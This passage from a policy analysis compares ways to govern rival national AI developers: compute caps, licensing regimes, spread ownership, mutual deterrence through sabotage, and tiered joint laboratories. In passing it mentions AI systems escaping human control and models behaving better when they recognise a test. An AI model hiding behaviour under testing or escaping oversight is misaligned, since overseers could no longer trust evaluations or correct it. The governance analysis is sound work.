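Both proposals set one limit for everyone, which affects a leader and a follower differently. Suppose that Ash's largest run is 10²⁶ FLOP and Birch's is 10²⁵. A cap of 10²⁴ would cut Ash's largest run to a hundredth of its size and Birch's to a tenth. A cap of 10²⁶ would stop Ash's runs from growing while Birch caught up. Aldia would lose its lead in training compute either way, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under their agreement.

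A proportional cap would cut both by the same fraction. If each fell to a tenth, Ash could train up to 10²⁵ FLOP and Birch up to 10²⁴. Birch would need better methods to close the gap. If its methods improved threefold a year, it would take 25 months to catch up, even if Ash's did not improve at all. Aldia would find this much easier to accept. It might also be safer if the agreement collapsed, because in the race models a leader with a comfortable margin takes more care. But Boria would be signing a treaty that kept it permanently second, and it could reasonably suspect that this was the purpose.

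Proportional caps also need a baseline. If each country's limit depended on its largest past training run, both governments would have a reason to rush through an enormous one before signing. Inspectors would then have to verify how much compute went into models trained before they arrived. Different national limits would tempt Beech to move to Aldia, where it could train larger models.

Arms treaties have used both approaches. The START treaty of 1991 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 deployed warheads each, but their arsenals were already close to equal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan came to resent the ratio and renounced the treaty in 1934.

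The MIRI draft's single cap would also leave laboratories unequal, because they would keep the chips and models they already had. If Ash had ten times as many chips as Birch, it could do ten times as many permitted runs and serve ten times as many customers, and the models it already had would probably be better for some years too. This advantage might persuade Aldia to accept an equal cap on each run. Boria would then have good reason to demand a limit on total computing power as well, which would force Aldia to switch off or give up chips it had already paid for.

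## Licensing several developers under common rules

A compute cap applies equally to careful and careless laboratories, whereas a licence depends on how a developer tests its models, protects them from theft, and responds when a test goes badly.

### One model's route through a licence

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) sketch three licences that would work together. They offer their thresholds only as examples and expect regulators to adjust the model threshold as methods improve.

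| What needs a licence | Example threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Plans submitted before training; a study of the risks; controls on access and copying |
| The company that trains it | No figure given | Secure systems; a record of keeping the rules |
| The data centre and its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre chips | An account of all chips; strong cybersecurity; no service to unlicensed companies or projects |

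Suppose Birch wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. It first shows Boria's regulator that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past. It then applies for approval to train the model. The application describes the training method, data and hardware, and includes a risk assessment by Birch or outside experts. If the regulator approves, Birch may start training, and the regulator can check that the run takes place on the declared hardware.

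Releasing a model needs a separate decision. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggests testing each model for specific dangerous capabilities before release. A model with none of them would be subject only to national policy. If the tests found any, the developer might still release the model with safeguards, or face tighter restrictions. Birch, for example, might get permission to sell online access but not to publish the weights, because it could withdraw online access if someone later discovered a new danger.

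Enforcement relies heavily on data centre operators, who must report customers that train frontier models and refuse those without a licence. If the regulator suspended Birch's licence, Birch would lose its computing power. But if Birch owned its data centre, it would have to cut off its own access, so the regulator would need its own inspectors or monitoring equipment there.

The example thresholds also leave a gap. A data centre with 900 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need no licence, but at full speed it could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about 13 days. A company training a larger model there would break the law, but the operator would have no duty to report it. Trager and colleagues recognise that developers might also split a run between several small centres, and suggest that regulators consider how close together and how well connected the chips are.

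### Certifying states instead of companies

In this design, Boria's regulator licenses Birch, and a new International AI Organization certifies that Boria has adopted the common standards and can enforce them. Birch's technical secrets stay with Boria's government. A country too small to run a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly.

Trager and colleagues borrow this arrangement mainly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines. It does not punish anyone, but the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country falls short of the standards. Under the AI version, member states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell that country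 advanced chips. Members would enforce the rules through their national laws, so a group of states could begin without a treaty.

A stricter version would make each country's certificate depend on enforcing these bans. If Boria lost its certificate and Aldia kept buying from it, Aldia would lose its own. Punishing a violator usually takes political effort that each country would rather leave to others, but under this rule members would have to make an effort to avoid punishing. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others that found treaties enforced through trade or finance are more likely to achieve their aims. They also warn that if one important market left, others might follow and the stricter version could collapse.

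Aviation is an unusually easy case for this method. Officials can see an airliner when it lands, but they cannot tell from a car or a medicine which AI helped to design it. The major powers also share an interest in safe flights. Trager and colleagues admit that these powers' interests diverge more over AI, and that some governments might use monitoring to learn about a rival's best companies. The threat of losing trade would probably deter a government from tolerating ordinary carelessness, but it might not deter one that expected AGI to bring it lasting dominance.

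### Chips as the reward for regulating

Chips for Peace, a proposal by former OpenAI employee O'Keefe, would make access to advanced AI hardware depend more directly on good regulation. Members would regulate their own frontier developers to a common standard, share the benefits of AI, and keep non-members from obtaining high-risk systems. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, because in 2024 they accounted for more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. The coalition would look for violations through inspections by a central body, reviews by other members, and national intelligence services. A member that broke the rules could lose access to frontier hardware and software.

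Expulsion threatens only countries that depend on other members' chips. If Aldia and its allies make the chips, they can cut off Boria, but Boria cannot do the same to them. The arrangement would therefore do least to restrain the country best placed to race. An import ban is more even-handed if Boria is a large market that Aldia's companies want to sell to. O'Keefe also notes that China is trying to build its own chip industry, which would weaken the threat further.

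The reward for joining has to be one that a member loses when it leaves. O'Keefe warns that a state might join, collect chips or model weights, and then defect with them. Online access to models is safer to share because the supplier can cut it off.

Members would also have to trust that they would keep receiving chips. Shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups for access to advanced chips, with almost no restrictions on a few close allies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect in May 2025. A government deciding whether to pass an unpopular AI law in return for chips would have good reason to worry that the next American administration might withdraw the offer.

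### Licences from an international agency

An international agency could license Ash and Birch itself. It would apply one standard to both and have no national champion to protect, whereas O'Keefe expects that governments may go easy on their own leading companies for reasons of national security. But he thinks direct international regulation "seems out of reach", since states will guard their control over domestic industry. Trager and colleagues prefer national regulators partly because they can respond faster to a violation. They also fear that technical secrets could leak through an international agency, as some scholars believe happened with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

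Certification should work reasonably well between allies but much less well between rivals, because Aldia would have to trust Boria's regulator to be honest about Birch. An audit of Boria's laws and staff could find an incompetent regulator but could easily miss one that was secretly helping Birch cheat. Joint inspection with a veto for each side, as in the MIRI draft, would deal with this. Aldia and Boria could adopt it for their largest models and leave the rest to national regulators, although each could then delay the other's laboratories for commercial reasons.

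### The gap for military AI

Trager and colleagues limit their plan to civilian AI, which they define as everything except systems built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. They expect military arms control to be slower and harder. The EU's AI Act also excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds comparable exemptions across its sample. The rules that do cover these systems are often unpublished. Under such an exemption, Aldia's army could build a model that Aldia's regulator would not have licensed for Ash.

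In September 2026, members of a dialogue between American and Chinese experts proposed limits on some military uses of AI. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons, or attacking nuclear command systems, on its own. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

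These measures could prevent an accident from turning into a war, but they restrict only how armed forces use AI, so a laboratory could obey all of them while racing to superintelligence. The hotline might also fail when needed. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States.

A Brookings article on US-Chinese cooperation suggests something closer to a common licence. It recommends that the two countries exchange testing methods for a short list of risks, including cyberattacks and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. If Aldia and Boria used the same tests, each would at least understand what the other's regulator meant by a pass.

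### What existing laws supply

The EU has the most complete set of parts for a licensing system. The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its most serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, examining models, imposing fines, and having models withdrawn from the European market. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval to start training a model or to release one.

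American states have enacted or proposed other parts of a licensing process. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois has an audit law, and outside audits could provide some of the evidence needed to grant a licence. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection against lawsuits.

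Neither the EU Act nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to get permission before training a model, and SB 813 would not have either. Adding that requirement would be the largest step from current law to a licensing regime, since without it someone could steal a dangerous model before any regulator acted. The laws also have no equivalent of the aviation rule that lets one country bar another's airlines if that country oversees them poorly.

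### Leaving companies in place but spreading ownership

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping private companies in charge of development but encouraging people and governments worldwide to buy shares in them. One country might own up to 20 per cent of a company. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. To make that promise more credible, companies could put data centres in several countries, and a sufficiently large group of foreign governments could hold the power to shut down data centres in the United States.

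Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. His model amounts to a licensing regime with more widely spread ownership if there are several. If there is only one, the United States could outlaw unlicensed AGI projects and license only the company it had chosen. A licensing law can therefore create a monopoly without being reworded if the regulator refuses everyone else.

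His argument is largely practical. The companies already exist, investors can pay for them, and property law is older and better tested than any new international body. He compares this with three other models:

- A national "Manhattan Project" would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live outside the United States. It would also concentrate power in security agencies with little outside scrutiny. Harry Truman, as vice-president, did not know about the original project until President Roosevelt died.
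- An international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics centre, would need large sums from governments and might be slow. Staff from many countries would make it hard to keep secrets.
- A new Intelsat would require a treaty and public money. It would also lack private shareholders, who would have a personal reason to oppose an American seizure.

Bostrom concedes that an organization like Intelsat might seem more legitimate, and that other countries would dislike paying American tax on their profits. China might also be more willing to close its laboratories for a joint project than for an American company. None of these arrangements, including his own, would stop competitors without a separate ban.

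Bostrom supports the claim about fairness with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. The coefficient for global share ownership is probably between 0.90 and 0.92. For a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, it would be 0.96. But this comparison is a poor guide to control, because his example gives some shares 1 vote, some 10 and some 1,000. If a company issued 90 shares with 1 vote, 9 with 10 votes and 1 with 1,000 votes, the owner of that last share would have 1 per cent of the profits and 85 per cent of the votes. He says that the numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely too.

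The race model gives a rough idea of how much shared profits might help. In the open race where Ash leads by 0.2, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.8 and the chance of disaster from 80 to 75 per cent if Boria bought 20 per cent of Ash and Birch valued Ash's success accordingly. Bostrom similarly expects that shares might make rivals race a little less but would not currently persuade them to stop. As in MacAskill's project, delays would hurt investors, so wide ownership could increase opposition to strict licences, including among foreign governments.

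### Writing a standard when nobody can measure safety

Licensing requires a safety standard for developers to meet. O'Keefe acknowledges that the content of such standards is still an open question, because nobody knows how to solve all the problems of making AI safe. Developers often train a model by having people judge its behaviour, which gets harder as the behaviour becomes more complicated. Inspectors face the same difficulty when they cannot tell whether a long piece of AI research is sound.

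A model that passes a very large number of tests may still fail many times in use. If a model completes *n* independent tests without a dangerous failure, a regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model fails in fewer than three tasks per million would take about a million clean tests, and if customers gave that model a billion tasks, it might still fail as many as 3,000 times. This calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model does not behave better when it recognises a test.

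Airlines can learn from records of millions of flights, including crashes. Regulators cannot wait for a similar record of superintelligent systems escaping control, because the world might not survive an escape.

Other parts of a licence are easier to judge. Inspectors can hire skilled hackers to try to steal the weights, check whether the declared chips did the declared training, and test whether a model helps people make a known pathogen. A licence limited to these matters would reduce theft and misuse, but it would do less to prevent loss of control, which is the most uncertain risk and the strongest reason to end the race.

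The effect of licensing depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Regulators who must show that a model is dangerous before they can refuse it will approve almost everything. If developers must instead prove that a model is safe, regulators may have to refuse every frontier model, which would turn licensing into a moratorium like the one around MAGIC, but with no laboratory exempt.

### Whether a licence slows anyone down

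A licensing regime between these extremes would control how developers behave much better than how fast they work. It would stop Birch from gaining an advantage by skipping a required test, but Birch would still want to finish before Ash. Requiring approval might not slow development much either. Suppose each laboratory produces a new model every six months and a review takes three months. If Birch can apply for its next model while it trains the current one, the review delays only the first model. If it must finish one model before applying for the next, the cycle takes nine months and Birch produces a third fewer models.

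Regulators may also be unable to keep up. Bostrom argues that ordinary regulation will fail if AI improves very quickly, because officials need time to draft and adopt rules. He compares the task to a military campaign, which depends on the judgement of commanders in the field. Governments might place officials inside each company who could stop a training run the same day. Those officials would have great power and few written rules, and Aldia would probably not trust Boria's officials to stop Birch while Birch was winning.

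A common licence could include a compute cap to control the pace of development directly. The cap would limit how far a laboratory could advance its AI if the safety tests were wrong, and the licence's other rules would cover theft, misuse and careless work below the cap.

The leading laboratories would strongly influence any of these rules, because they know most about which tests are possible. They might favour security measures they already have but a smaller rival such as Alder could not afford. To limit this kind of influence, the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for responsibly produced wood, gives its environmental, social and economic members equal voting power. An AI body could copy that rule, but it would still need Ash and Birch to explain how their models work.

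## Relying on mutual deterrence

Caps and licences depend on governments signing an agreement and keeping it. Mutual deterrence, which Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), might restrain Aldia and Boria without an agreement, because leaders who expect a rival to sabotage their bid for dominance may hold back.

Mutual assured AI malfunction is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas here a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before it was finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, objects that a state might not know who had attacked it and that retaliation would be unreliable. The difference from nuclear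 deterrence helps Hendrycks and Khoja answer this objection, because if a state only wants to disrupt the project, its rival need not know who did it.

Rivals would respond in steps, starting with spying and escalating to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities. Aldia would have a chance to back down at each step.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, also published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the claim that they should. He estimates a 70 per cent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather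 than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that all of this happens. These are one researcher's guesses, but even someone who thinks each step is more likely than not can doubt that all three will happen.

Deterrence works only if Boria sees the bid in time, can stop it, and prefers acting to waiting. Both governments must also have a similar idea of what counts as a bid, and the resulting conflict must stay limited.

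### Seeing the bid in time

The clearest example of a bid is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and design their own successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to notice because intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology, most laboratories have weak security, and in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

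*Refining MAIM* (2025), a MIRI essay by David Abecassis that does not represent the whole institute's views, warns that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Even developers cannot reliably predict how well their next model will perform a particular task, and later training can extend a finished model's abilities. A foreign government would have to judge these abilities from a distance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

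METR's study of Anthropic suggests how hard it might be for Boria's spies to tell how much a rival's AI progress has sped up. Even though METR had the company's cooperation, estimates of the speedup varied widely depending on the method, and the spies would have much less access.

Delaney adds that a government could still misread accurate reports from its spies. Influential figures in China seem more likely than those in the US to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence.

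Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to allow them. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because Boria cannot convincingly threaten to punish a violation it has no way of seeing. To get inspectors in, it might have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, which Aldia would probably treat as blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That fairly answers the charge that deterrence creates the danger. But someone choosing a regime also needs to know whether it would work when visibility is poor, and a regime that begins with inspectors has an advantage in that respect.

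### Agreeing on what counts as a bid

A red line is an act that one state has warned will bring a response. Hendrycks suggests drawing it at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. But laboratories approach this point gradually. OpenAI's agents improved quickly at research tasks during 2026, yet there was no single week in which a rival clearly should have acted. Aldia could also advance in small steps, none of them large enough to justify sabotage.

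Moreover, better programming models also bring automated research closer, so Boria may have to object to commercial products.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Laws also constrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" is too vague a threshold to shape anyone's expectations, and they want governments to keep discussing which developments they would find intolerable. If talks fail, Aldia would learn from early sabotage that it had gone too far.

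The comparison with the power grid helps only up to a point, because both governments would recognise a national blackout when it happened but could argue for months about whether research at Ash was fully automated. Aldia might also mistake a small act of sabotage, meant as a warning, for the start of a larger attack.

Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train frontier models. Outsiders could monitor these activities more easily, but this earlier line would prevent advanced AI development altogether, delaying some of its benefits. Deterrence would then have much the same effect as a strict compute cap.

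### Stopping the project

Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are very vulnerable. Frontier training uses hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Chip supply chains are fragile too. Protecting everything would take time and money that Ash would otherwise spend getting ahead.

According to MIRI's essay, sabotage is likely to delay a project rather than end it. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides have often sabotaged each other and carried on at a slower pace. Abecassis admits that the sample is limited, but he has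 not yet seen attacks halt AI development in any game, even when they were unrestricted.

A delay may not be enough to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, argue that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI programme as by having it sabotaged. If so, the threat of sabotage gives Aldia little reason not to try.

This objection would be very strong if Boria threatened all frontier work. Hendrycks and Khoja propose threatening only the riskiest methods, especially recursion, so Ash could avoid those methods and keep the rest of its programme. They also think deterrence would be useful against a state determined to race, because having to defend its projects would slow the state down and reveal its intentions.

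Projects may become easier to hide as methods improve. If training costs fell threefold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. Boria might then have to watch thousands of ordinary data centres. A deterrent that depends on a few enormous sites could stop working even if neither government changed its policy.

### When a state would rather strike than wait

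Whether Boria acts depends on what it thinks will happen if it doesn't. Boria should strike if the loss it expects to prevent is greater than the loss it expects from a war:

**p × s × D > q × W**

Here *p* is the chance that Aldia will dominate Boria if Boria does nothing, and *D* is how bad that would be. The strike reduces that chance by a fraction *s*. It also has a probability *q* of starting a major war, and *W* is how bad that war would be.

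Suppose, for illustration, that Boria rates the harm from domination at 100 and the harm from a major war at 200. A strike would halve the chance of domination but carry a 10 per cent chance of war. Boria should then strike if it thinks the chance of domination is above 40 per cent. At 40 per cent, the expected harm a strike prevents (0.4 × 0.5 × 100) equals the expected harm it risks through war (0.1 × 200), since both are 20.

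A modest change in an intelligence estimate can reverse the decision on whether to strike. Suppose Boria's analysts suspect Ash of starting a recursion. They put the chance of domination at 60 per cent if they are right and 10 per cent if they are wrong. If they are 50 per cent confident, the overall chance is 35 per cent, and striking at once is worse than doing nothing. If they are 70 per cent confident, it is 45 per cent, and striking is better.

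Boria could also wait three months, learn the truth and then choose. The table gives its expected loss from each option, assuming that Aldia cannot achieve domination during those months.

| Confidence that a recursion has begun | Strike now | Never strike | Wait, if a later strike would work as well | Wait, if a later strike would remove only 30% of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5 | 35 | 30 | 35 |
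| 70% | 42.5 | 45 | 38 | 45 |

If a strike would work equally well later, Boria does best to wait in both cases. If progress is fast enough to make a later strike much less effective, Boria would strike immediately at 70 per cent confidence, despite a 30 per cent chance that no recursion had begun. At 50 per cent, it would never strike, even if the suspicion later proved correct.

Quiet sabotage needs much less evidence. If it removed only a quarter of the danger and had a 2 per cent chance of starting a war, Boria would prefer it to doing nothing once the chance of domination passed 16 per cent. This might explain why sabotage is so common in the tabletop exercises.

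The real values are hard to estimate. Delaney notes that even an early superintelligence might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, which would make domination less likely. Boria might also hope to stay close behind by copying Aldia's methods or stealing its model weights. However, even if Aldia promised not to abuse its power, Boria could not enforce that promise once Aldia was dominant. The chance that Ash would lose control of its system gives Boria another reason to act, and Hendrycks and Khoja think it would alarm even Aldia's allies.

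Some RAND researchers would rather make a strike unnecessary. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. In the example, if better defences reduced the chance of domination after a recursion from 60 to 35 per cent, Boria would not strike even if it were certain that a recursion had begun. But resilience would not stop the race, and Frelinger and Mueller say that their strategy does not restrict the pace of AI progress.

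### Keeping the conflict limited

Gradual steps are supposed to keep a dispute from turning into a war. Boria could begin with minor disruption and stop if Aldia agreed to talk. Delaney thinks Aldia might well back down, since its public would probably care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. But its leaders might fear looking weak or decide that Boria was bluffing. If Boria kept racing while sabotaging Ash, Aldia would have even less reason to stop.

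Using force would be especially dangerous. AI data centres also serve the wider economy and armed forces, so an attack meant to stop one project might look like the start of a general war. Delaney adds that the United States might mistake a conventional Chinese missile for a nuclear one.

Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which means threatening to make the project fail, from deterrence by punishment, which means threatening harm beyond the project. Denial is usually more stable. But if sabotage only delays Ash, Boria may have to threaten punishment severe enough to outweigh what Aldia hopes to gain.

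Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence already invites conflict, and that agreed steps, regular talks and verification would make it less volatile. They also advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that those who favour MAIM should build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would endanger fewer people, and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity.

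This advice conflicts with a central purpose of licensing. Inspectors would want Ash to protect its model weights against the most capable thieves, but deterrence requires that Boria's agencies can still get in. A weakness left for Boria could also help criminals. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, so Ash's security would have to be good enough to stop terrorists but not Boria's agencies.

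Delaney thinks the case for forcing a long delay is strong, even at some risk of escalation, if making superintelligence safe is nearly impossible without one. Someone who expects the technical problem to be manageable, or nuclear winter to be especially terrible, should be more reluctant to force a delay.

### From threats to agreements

In its simplest form, deterrence substitutes for agreement. Aldia and Boria spy on each other, prepare their responses and hope that caution prevails. Hendrycks and Khoja intend this arrangement to last only some years, until states can move to one with better verification.

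They also see deterrence as a way to get governments to negotiate. States will not quickly accept inspections without a strong reason, and the prospect of sabotage might be one. Boria could offer to limit Birch and Beech if Aldia limited Ash and Alder. This is more plausible than either state stopping alone, but neither would gain much from the deal unless it could verify the other's compliance.

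Deterrence can also enforce an existing agreement. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. It would concentrate most of the world's frontier computing power in a few monitored sites, starting with existing data centres. AI research above a compute threshold could happen only there, and the threshold would fall as methods improved. The organisation would develop safe models and monitor how members used them.

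If a member broke the rules, the organisation could first restrict its access to the best models and then cut its computing power. A large enough minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could also shut down the machines with remote off-switches. As a last resort, a state could attack a computing site on its own, which is one reason to put the sites far from cities. Members could also use the off-switches or an attack to stop the organisation itself if somebody captured it.

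With ten equal members, a 30 per cent rule would let any three stop the work. Aldia could then not protect Ash by persuading most governments not to act, but three members could also use a shutdown to extract unrelated concessions.

Concentrating the chips would change Boria's calculation. Suppose, again for illustration, that an off-switch removed 90 per cent of the danger and had a 2 per cent chance of starting a war. By the same formula, Boria would want to use the switch whenever it thought the chance of domination was above about 4 per cent. That makes the threat much more believable than the threat of a missile strike, but it could also lead to frequent interruptions on weak evidence.

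The plan assumes that states have already agreed to put most of their chips under common supervision. To bring about that agreement, European governments, especially France and Britain, would announce in deliberately vague terms that they might intervene if others developed AI past certain thresholds outside a cooperative framework. Those warnings would raise all the earlier doubts about red lines and escalation, even when directed at an ally. The finished regime would also allow much less competition than ordinary deterrence does. Because frontier research would be confined to supervised sites, the regime would be close to a joint monopoly that its members could switch off.

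### Several developers, none of them safer

Ordinary deterrence could leave all four laboratories operating. Boria would threaten Ash only when Ash seemed close to giving Aldia a decisive advantage, and Aldia would treat Birch the same way. Neither threat requires a laboratory to test its models, protect them from theft or stop when a test goes badly. If Ash and Birch were equally careless but neither was ahead, their governments might have no strategic reason to interfere.

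Keeping rivals level could make matters worse, because in the race models closely matched enemies take the fewest precautions. Repeated sabotage might slow both laboratories without making either more careful, and fear of spies might lead them to share fewer warnings about dangerous behaviour in their models. The delay would give researchers more time to work on safety, but the laboratories could spend that time hardening their data centres and trying to catch up.

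The main exception is threats aimed specifically at recursion, which would discourage a method that might let AI systems escape human control no matter who used it. Yet Ash could obey that limit and still release a model that helped criminals make a pathogen, or train one with faults that its tests missed. Preventing either would require common safety rules, and Boria would need some way to insist on them even when Aldia was not about to win.

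## Combining a joint laboratory with capped national developers

Three proposals roughly resemble a tiered regime, in which national developers such as Ash and Birch must stay below a limit and one joint laboratory may exceed it. *Taking control* exempts MAGIC from a worldwide compute cap. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, starts with national bans and licences, then adds an international commission and a joint research unit called GUARD. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions: domestic regulation, an international inspection agency, an agreement on chips, and an American-led project with allies and companies.

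| | *Taking control* | *A Narrow Path* | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main line | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Licences for large models and data centres | Extra scrutiny from 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Lower tier | Companies in every country | Licensed national developers | Regulated companies, until the project absorbs them |
| Upper tier | MAGIC, with staff from all member states | GUARD | The United States, its allies and partner companies |
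| What passes down | Safety tests, safeguards and expertise | Methods for building AI that people can control | Shared benefits, and chips for states that regulate well |

### Where the lines fall

*Taking control* would allow companies to train models below MAGIC's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Above a second, lower threshold, they would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of extinction is acceptably low. Miotti's companion treaty sets the lower threshold at 10²¹ FLOP, which sixteen H100 chips could reach in about 17 hours.

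The evidence might include proof that the model cannot deceive people on its own, or that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. But *Taking control* says that experts do not yet know how to supply such evidence. If regulators therefore refused almost everyone in the middle range, the real limit on Ash and Birch would be 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the stated cap.

*A Narrow Path* is meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while states build a stable system of oversight. In a brief for American lawmakers, ControlAI would require a training licence for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Another of its briefs adds a licence for data centres that can do more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about the speed of 100 H100 chips. A centre of that size would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators would therefore know about a data centre long before it could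 finish a run that needed a training licence.

The plan also bans AI systems that improve other AI systems. The ban would slow the lower tier's search for better methods. To spare ordinary software, *A Narrow Path* limits the ban to systems that developers produce through mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. That still covers ChatGPT and nearly every other modern AI product.

Belfield's threshold triggers risk assessments and might later require developers to get approval before training, but it does not forbid large runs. He expects it to rise over time so that it catches only a few frontier systems, whereas MAGIC would have to lower its cap as methods improved. His international agency would check each country's regulation, and countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips.

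The cost of training would partly serve as a cap in this design. Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power. Reaching that scale would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could raise. The allied project would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and then take in the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

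If Aldia led this project, Boria would see it as a rival's laboratory with more members. Boria might accept inspections to keep buying chips, but it would have no share in the upper tier. The project could end a race among Aldia's own companies and allies well before it did anything about Birch and Beech. *Taking control* deals with the main rivals sooner, because it expects the United States and China to join the same laboratory. But its timetable, which had most major AI powers signing a treaty within a year of the British AI summit of November 2023, proved far too hopeful.

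### How a tenfold lead shrinks

Suppose the national cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and the joint laboratory may use ten times as much. Everyone starts with the same methods. The joint laboratory trains one model at its limit, then stops for a year to study it. During that year, its researchers use small experiments to find a method that gets the same result from a third of the compute.

As long as the method stays secret, Ash's best permitted model remains ten times behind the joint laboratory's. If the method leaks, Ash can do with 10²⁴ FLOP what used to take 3 × 10²⁴, and the joint laboratory's finished model is only 3.3 times ahead. The table also includes a gain of 7.2 times, the estimated effect of the transformer.

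| Gain from the leaked method | Ash's largest permitted run, measured by the old methods | Lead of the joint laboratory's finished model | Cap needed to restore a tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 times | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 times | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 7.2 times | 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.4 times | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | 10²³ FLOP |

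The joint laboratory could recover its lead by training a new model at 10²⁵ FLOP with the better method. But that model would be more capable than the one it had stopped to study. Leaks would therefore pressure the laboratory to move on before it was ready, even though it had no lawful competitor.

The laboratory's methods could also spread without being stolen. Boria's scientists would go home after a few years at the laboratory. Governments that had paid for the research would ask to see it. If the laboratory sold online access to its model, Ash could train a smaller model on the answers. Belfield acknowledges that his scheme would be much less compelling if methods improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

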